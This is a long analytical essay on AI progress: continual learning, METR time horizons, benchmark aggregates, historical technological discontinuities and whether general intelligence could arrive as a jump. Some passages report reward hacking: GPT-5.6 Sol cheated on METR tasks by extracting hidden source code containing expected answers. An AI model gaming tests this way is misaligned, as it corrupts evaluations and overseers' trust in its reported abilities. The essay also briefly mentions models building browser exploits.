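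In a large model each weight contributes to many skills, so an update can damage much more. Developers limit the damage during training by mixing many kinds of examples in large batches, but an agent at work gets its experience one event at a time. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Javed says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gets round this by pooling data from many users before each update. Pooling doesn't help a user who wants to teach her own copy something nobody else needs.

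Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made the best-known case for agents that never stop learning. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. They argue that human writing is running out as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Agents should therefore produce their own data by acting. These agents would differ from chatbots in four ways:

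- They would have one long stream of experience instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act on the world and observe it directly, through software, sensors and machines.
- Their rewards would come from consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of the advice.
- They would reason in whatever form worked best, which needn't resemble human language, and would correct their predictions against what happened.

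DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could practise on that scale because a program checked its proofs. A health agent has far less to practise on, because it gets only one night of sleep data per user per day and has to work out whether its advice affected that sleep.

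Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, as Nichols (2026) reported in July in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They want algorithms that learn "without storing or replaying data", according to *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* in The Indian Express. Their approach to preventing forgetting has two parts. First, every weight gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and the network learns these step sizes as it goes. If the toy network had learned to hold its first weight still, the third would have risen by 2 and both answers would have been right. Second, the algorithm keeps adding units with fresh random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with. Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm for this second part, called continual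 backprop, in *Nature* in 2024.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have not yet demonstrated a cure in a large language model. Javed says developers couldn't apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with current hardware.

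Other researchers have had partial successes. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary further training, a useful result for a narrow prediction problem. For language models, the Russian news site Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that turns invented news events into articles and questions and trains a model on them. Gemma 3's accuracy on those events was 79% with Synapse, compared with 54% with another method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

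The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without any training tools. Its best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would in lasting learning.

### Will notes do instead?

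Sonya Huang, one of the two investors who interviewed Sutton and Javed, questioned whether the weights have to change. She suggested that the weights could hold skills everybody needs, while the context (the text the model can currently see) holds whatever is particular to one user. A model can read its notes each morning, as a new employee reads a handover file. Silver and Sutton partly support this idea in a footnote that counts adapting to feedback in the context as a form of learning. Keeping and summarising earlier reasoning also made a very large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

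Suppose an agent's context holds a million tokens and each day's work produces another million. After 250 working days, the context has room for an average of 4,000 tokens per day, or about 3,000 words. That's plenty for recording decisions, preferences and mistakes to avoid, and more than a human employee would normally write in daily notes.

But notes are a poor way to store a skill. Someone can read everything about the violin and still be unable to play it. Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. He thinks an agent needs the same ability to replace what it has learned, even something that had been true for 20 years. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but he objects to leaving everything there.

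For a lot of office work, good notes and a new model every few months may well be enough.

### A hundred million proofs

Astra adapted quickly on ARC-AGI-3, but only after training on an enormous amount of text and practice, so its quick adaptation is different from sample efficiency. Training is slow partly because each example changes the weights only slightly, and larger changes would do more of the damage seen in the toy network. Another problem in reinforcement learning is that a long attempt may earn only one bit of feedback.

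A student who wrote five proofs a day for ten years would finish about 18,000, so AlphaProof's 100 million is more than 5,000 times as many. The student also learns from reading proofs and attending lessons, but counting those wouldn't make up the difference.

Sutton himself gives a good reason not to worry about this. Digital minds are easy to copy, so once one agent has learned something, nobody needs to train the next one from scratch. Unlike the cost of a human education, the cost of training can then be spread across many people. If a training run costs a billion dollars and the model serves 100 million people, that is ten dollars each.

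An agent can't learn by copying when there is no data to copy. Javed imagines a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. There are no recordings of people doing this, so either engineers have to build a simulator or the drone has to learn from its own flights. Huang replied that several self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to correct those simulators whenever they didn't match real roads, and he would like the agent to make those corrections itself.

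His answer rests on what he and Sutton call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, not least because it contains other agents, so whatever an agent learns in advance will be a rough approximation that it has to keep correcting. Sutton therefore dismisses synthetic data, meaning training data that developers generate artificially, as "a big mistake". That seems too strong, since developers have made large gains in mathematics and programming by training models on tasks they constructed. The hypothesis is more persuasive as a warning about tasks that nobody has prepared for, which a general intelligence is supposed to handle.

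### Long jobs and the 80% problem

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Horizons are given in human time, so an agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

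The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR published those for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit at 50%, and the 80% figure comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
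| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

METR changed its set of tasks before testing Mythos Preview, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the job. If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

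$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate λ, its 50% horizon is ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ, and its 80% horizon is ln 1.25/λ, or 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever λ is. Based on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, its 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so this model predicts that it would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks, but it succeeded on only 80%. This is probably because tasks differ in more than length. An agent that can't do certain kinds of work will fail even short tasks of those kinds, but it will complete long tasks of the kinds that suit it. Making fewer mistakes per minute wouldn't help it with work it can't do at all.

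Data from real work shows the same thing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, and 46% would have fallen to about 21%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over only the long ones that look suitable.

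Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's charts badly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR measures how long tasks take skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold adjustment leaves a three- or fourfold gap, and Naam is right that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones.

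Cheating has also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts cheating attempts.

In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of professional work that covers 11 fields and gives an agent up to eight hours per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some scores in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The tasks came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit from showing that models need more training.

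GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks later. OpenAI says it answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 91% per attempt. That is good enough for an analyst only if somebody checks the work.

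Reliability is nevertheless the gap that has most clearly been closing. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October. Some jobs also don't need a dependable agent. If an answer takes a day to produce but a minute to check, an agent that fails half the time still saves a lot of work.

### Driving lessons

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks excitement about mathematics has distracted people from what machines can't do. On 22 November he replied to Elon Musk, who had taken the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours behind the wheel, yet no car has reached level 5 automation despite billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). (A level-5 car could drive itself anywhere a competent person could.) He added that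 no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

LeCun's point about sample efficiency holds even if the 17-year-old's whole life counts as training. One reader fairly objected that she had already had 17 years of it, since she arrives at her first lesson knowing what a pedestrian is and what happens when heavy objects collide. But those years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and even one billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much.

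Another reader pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, and claimed that they drive better than people. This is a better objection to the driving example, because driving a taxi without a human in areas the operator has prepared is a real physical skill, while "level 5" requires a car to handle every road. The objection doesn't apply to household robots, because a home contains far more kinds of object and task than a road, and robots have no comparable store of recordings. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would need more than 270 years to gather a billion hours of experience.

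The internet doesn't help much either. Sutton points out that nobody learns to speak by being told how to move each muscle, and Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact mouth movements, he would make a different sound. A robot likewise has to learn what works for its own body, in real time, as its motors wear and its surroundings change.

Researchers have made some progress in the laboratory. Silver and Sutton list handling a Rubik's cube among the successes of reinforcement learning, but that is one object in a controlled setting. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes work by a team including LeCun on robots that meet unexpected conditions, such as different lighting or an object that is lighter than it should be. Their world model, a learned simulation that predicts the results of actions, responds to these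 mismatches while the robot is planning. So LeCun is working on both physical skill and learning after deployment, and he evidently sees them as connected.

Whether these physical limitations count against general intelligence depends on the definition. The psychometric definition leaves out physical skill, but OpenAI's is based on economically valuable work, much of which involves lifting, fixing or looking after things. A person who can't move can still be a brilliant physicist, and it would be odd to deny that her intelligence is general. LeCun's argument is stronger if the robots' failures are evidence of slow learning and a weak grasp of how the world works, rather than just a lack of dexterity.

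### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has little feedback for teaching an agent to choose research questions. Lean can check a proof, but no program can determine whether a question is worth five years of a researcher's work.

METR looked for this weakness in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report its latest tests, which included more open-ended tasks than before. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would count less against the models if the same judges, who design evaluations for a living, would also have rejected most human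 proposals. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, wasn't surprised by the outcome.

OpenAI's researchers similarly said that people came up with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, but one pretraining specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but doubted that this would last long. The researchers were judging their own importance, so they may have overstated it.

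In June, Sutton gave a more sweeping explanation, arguing that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The proofs of the following months are hard to reconcile with this, at least in mathematics, where an agent can use Lean to check its work. His argument is still somewhat persuasive where no such checker exists.

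Silver and Sutton had already proposed a way to supply the missing feedback. The user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns measurements like heart rate and step count into a reward. The user then says whether she is satisfied, and the system adjusts how it combines the measurements. This could work well for fitness, but the consequences of choosing a research direction take years to arrive, and there are few of them to learn from. An agent could also learn to improve the measurements without achieving the goal, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it searched for hidden answers.

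Developers also use a less ambitious method, breaking professional judgement into items that can be marked. IBTimes UK describes a legal test in which a submission must meet every requirement in a detailed brief and scores zero if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes it more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. A lot of work that looks like a matter of taste may be checkable in this way, though somebody still has to decide what belongs in the brief.

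An agent that does excellent work on goals chosen by people would still be very useful, and many people would prefer it to one that chose its own. But it wouldn't meet a definition of AGI that requires a machine to do the work of both a research director and her staff.

### More training or a new idea?

Current methods are most likely to improve reliability. METR's and OpenAI's measurements both show it rising, and even Naam, who thinks the charts are misleading, agrees that it is rising and disputes only how fast. The next most likely improvement is in work that is hard to verify. Developers can extend reinforcement learning to any task for which they can write a good marking scheme, but nobody has shown how to write one for choosing a worthwhile problem.

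Researchers disagree more sharply about physical skill. The success of simulation in self-driving suggests that enough engineering can produce a competent specialist. LeCun wants world models that learn how things behave, while Sutton and Javed want agents to build such models themselves, using their own concepts. MuZero learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari. Sutton claims that no system yet does both, but Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on concepts the agent has discovered for itself.

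The demand for a new method is strongest in lasting learning and sample efficiency. Huang suggests that context and memory may cover much of the first, while Sutton and Javed think both need different learning algorithms. Sutton calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. That is a little milder than the view the Indian Express attributes to him and LeCun, that language models are a dead end. In 2025, Sutton and Silver wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation, but by the time Sutton founded Oak Lab, he was saying that deep learning needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

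Javed expects any such reworking to make performance worse before making it better, so he thinks the large companies, which have products to sell, won't attempt it. If he's right, the new method would score worse than existing ones on every benchmark for years, and forecasters would get little warning of its arrival from the trends they watch.

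## Have AI capabilities jumped before?

AI systems have often made sudden gains on a single test, but progress has been much steadier on measures that combine many tests. The clearest change in those broader measures came in 2024, when the rate of improvement roughly doubled. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how unusual a large jump would be.

### From pyramids to superconductors

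AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched the history of technology for abrupt progress. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and looking through Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). They followed up by measuring 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges to book production.

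AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that passed. Suppose a record was growing by 2 units a year when it reached 600, and five years later it stands at 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of past progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the field has only caught up with its trend. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher also judged the earlier trend clear enough for the departure to be surprising.

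*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one such jump. Such jumps occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years.

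The transatlantic flight is the most instructive of the ten, because aeroplane speeds had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the pace of a record-breaking liner, and planes got faster every year after that. But none could compete for the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919 at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record all at once. The missiles had to cross a similar threshold, and Grace says someone watching the underlying trends could plausibly have predicted their jump.

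The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

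Two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. The neural network AlexNet won an image recognition competition in 2012, but the competition had been running for only two years before that, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare its result with.

### How common are jumps really?

The 32% figure is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts sought out trends that had jumped. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, read about each, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had a "big" discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. He raised the estimate to about 30% for AI because he knew more about it than about a random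 technology, though he admits the adjustment wasn't principled.

His method has the opposite weakness, because it relies on one person's impression of each technology. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere thought seven of them had plausibly made a big jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Eight cases can't settle much, but they suggest that a technology's reputation for having changed everything is a poor guide to whether its measured progress jumped.

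Another reader objected to the whole exercise because, with enough hindsight and enough variables, someone can make almost any development look continuous. The growth of European ships, the reader argued, was certainly not continuous for Tokugawa Japan. This is a good reason not to take comfort in a smooth graph, but it doesn't undermine the use of such graphs for forecasting, where the aim is to find out whether anyone could have seen the change coming.

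Participants in the same discussion also considered GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model of four months earlier. Yet it predicted text about as well as expected from an established trend for models of its size. One participant argued that if GPT-3 was a jump at all, it was a jump in spending. Another answered that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts had identified came from spending, and that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still jump in its ability to reason or write code.

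### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply at that size.

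Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two rules. One requires the answer to match the correct string exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Under exact matching, a model that adds two numbers and gets one digit wrong scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

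The effect is strongest on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability

$$S = p^{50}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task 0.5% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. As accuracy per step rises slowly from 90% to 99%, a graph of finished tasks stays flat for years and then rises sharply.

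The jump is still real. Someone who wants her accounts done has no use for 45 correct steps out of 50, so the harsh score measures what she cares about. But a forecaster with the right measurements needn't be surprised by the jump. Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that exact matching hides gradual progress.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some abilities appear only after models pass a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same happened when models got partial credit for the probability they assigned to the right option. Past that level, performance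 rose gradually as prediction got better, so the improvement started late but was not a leap.

Chance can also produce a jump. *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained many copies of the same small networks that differed only in their random starting settings. On tasks such as counting sequences longer than any in training, copies tended to either find a general method or miss it, with few in between. The share that found it changed with network size. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer who trains only one network at each size will probably see a complete failure followed by a complete success.

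Reinforcement learning seems especially prone to sudden learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models on families of artificial programming problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. They first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only full solutions. The models received almost no reward for a long time, then abruptly reached nearly perfect scores.

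The training method helps to explain the shape, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. That rises to 15% if it succeeds once in 100 tries, and 81% if it succeeds once in 10. Each success makes the next more likely, so progress is imperceptible at first and then accelerates.

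The word "grokking" comes from earlier work on small networks that memorise their training examples and, much later, suddenly start getting new examples right. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed one such network that had learned to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. The mechanism for calculating answers rather than recalling them had been developing inside the network well before its test score improved. So even here, a suitable measurement would have given some warning, but the researchers could only design it because they had worked out how the finished network did the sums.

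Each of these examples involves a single skill, and most come from artificial tasks. A language model has thousands of skills and acquires them at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that this is why overall prediction error falls so smoothly, as the sum of many small jumps. If this is right, sudden learning is common inside models but tells us little about whether general ability will jump, because that would require many skills to arrive together.

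### One score from forty benchmarks

The best available measure of many skills at once is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few models have taken every test, and old tests become too easy for new models. The method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gets round this much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers, using the pupils who sat both. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

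$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary, and "steady progress" means steady on this scale.

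The best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested the finding by fitting several kinds of curve and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and a pair of separate straight lines gave the best predictions.

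Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. In its analysis of data from September 2026, the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year, while the best older-style models gained 6. Over two years, that difference adds up to 16 points, more than any single model has ever added to the record.

The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that the faster trend in time horizons began around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and that it includes several models without built-in reasoning. In Epoch AI's scores, the record among models of this kind rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the next eight months, up to GPT-4.5. The margins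 of error are several points wide, so this is only suggestive, but something besides reasoning was probably speeding up progress.

Epoch AI also warns that its method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be spread out. The index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence, because both depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, the kind developers have been training on since 2024. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be graded automatically.

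### ARC-AGI-3 against the index

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, which ARC Prize called a step change. The index continued much as before that year.

On the Epoch index, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and Astra raised it to 167 on 3 September. Astra's gain was 4.5 points in 86 days, compared with the 3.5 predicted by a trend of 15 points a year. The extra point is too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, which alone moved Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before Astra came out, predicted 165.3 for a new record on that date, and Astra's score is within the 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. On a second aggregate, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored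 the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

The S-shaped curve shows how both results can be true. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 165, but one has a gentle curve (α = 0.15) and the other a steep one (α = 1). When capability rises from 162.5 to 167, the score rises from 41% to 57% on the gentle benchmark and from 8% to 88% on the steep one. ARC-AGI-3 may well be steep, because an agent makes almost no progress in a game until it grasps the rules, and then it can usually finish.

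Steepness can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, at 161.1 and 161.6, but they scored 7.8% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The games evidently require some specific skill in which the two models differ, such as keeping useful notes. The index averages dozens of benchmarks, which dilutes a gain in one such skill.

Even taken at face value, Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 was smaller than it looks. The best score had risen by about 30 points in the four months to late July, when Claude Opus 5 came out. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months, but they took six weeks. By AI Impacts' rule, that is a discontinuity of about three months, though the earlier trend is too short to be called robust.

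The index itself may have started rising faster in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The earlier trend predicted 168 for that week, and Epoch AI's 90% range reached to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra then matched that score. Two models from different companies make a fluke less likely. Globaia reports that METR also estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR said, though, that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. A few more months of scores should show whether the index is now rising faster or these were just two good models.

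The aggregate score is the better guide for forecasting general intelligence, because generality means being good at many things and a jump on one test is weak evidence about the others. For someone worried about a particular danger, the relevant ability is the better guide. Bogaart and colleagues report in their newsletter that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 152 on the index, about ten points behind the leader, but that score would have been of no use to a browser's security team.

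Real-world consequences can also jump. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws by itself. Some of the spike may reflect organisations looking harder after the announcement, but it resembles the transatlantic flight in that a gradually improving ability became good enough for a new use, and a number that had little to do with AI jumped.

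### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the first reasoning models

AlphaGo is the strongest candidate for a real jump. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* gave it a rating of 3,140, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program. DeepMind estimated that 230 points was roughly one amateur rank, so AlphaGo was ahead by about five ranks. Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year, so AlphaGo jumped around five years ahead of the trend.

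Part of AlphaGo's lead came from money. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant cites AlphaGo as an example of a sudden increase in resources producing better results. But the version that ran on a single machine was still rated 2,890, about four years ahead, so extra hardware during play accounts for only a small part of the lead. The hardware DeepMind used for training may account for more.

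AlphaZero, usually the more celebrated program, was hardly a jump in chess. It played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, according to the same survey, and the version of Stockfish was about a year old. AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish within hours, but this was the training time of a single program and doesn't show how fast the field advanced.

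AlphaZero was new in the range of games it could play, which also included the Japanese game shogi. AI Impacts mentions the claim that this was a discontinuity in playing many games with the same system, but hasn't investigated it, and asks whether anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure before. If nobody had, there was no trend for AlphaZero to break. This seems a slightly unfair result for an important advance, and it shows that the method can't be used to detect progress on abilities people haven't yet thought to measure.

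The first reasoning models made large gains on individual tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the AIME maths contest and o1 solved 74%. On the Epoch index, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, beating a record of 130.0 set less than three months earlier. The record had been rising by 3 points a year since GPT-4, so the gain equalled 2.2 years of progress, or a discontinuity of about two years after subtracting the time since the previous record. The discontinuity is under a year when measured against the trend of 6 points a year that Epoch AI later fitted to all the older-style models.

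None of these advances comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is better suited to slower technologies, such as pyramids, than to language models. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress would be 140 points, while the whole distance from Meta's smallest LLaMA model of February 2023 to Claude Fable 5.2 is 78 points. Language models could therefore change radically without ever making a ten-year jump.

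The reasoning models also fit a pattern that Grace noticed in the older technologies. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often less important than the change in the rate of progress that accompanies it. For example, the new superconductors of 1987 were 140 years ahead of their trend, and the record temperature then rose about fourteen times as fast as before.

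## Is there reason to expect a jump on the way to general intelligence?

There is some reason to expect a jump, but the arguments for one mostly assume that AI still lacks something important and will gain it all at once. If the missing piece first appears in crude versions, the jump will be smaller or won't happen. The steady record of the broad indexes and the rarity of large jumps in other technologies can't settle the question, because past trends don't reflect a method that nobody has found yet.

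### One missing algorithm

The simplest argument for a jump runs as follows:

1. General intelligence rests on a fairly simple method of learning.
2. Today's AI systems don't use it.
3. Researchers tend to find simple methods in a few steps, perhaps one.
4. So the step that completes this method will bring a large, sudden gain in ability.

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, gives a detailed version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better than people in essentially every field. His evidence for the first premise is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million copies of roughly the same small unit, which start out random and learn everything from vision to physics. The design can't be too complicated, because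 it has to fit in the genome. Nobody knows how it works, and simulations of the rival theories are only toy models. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has written down.

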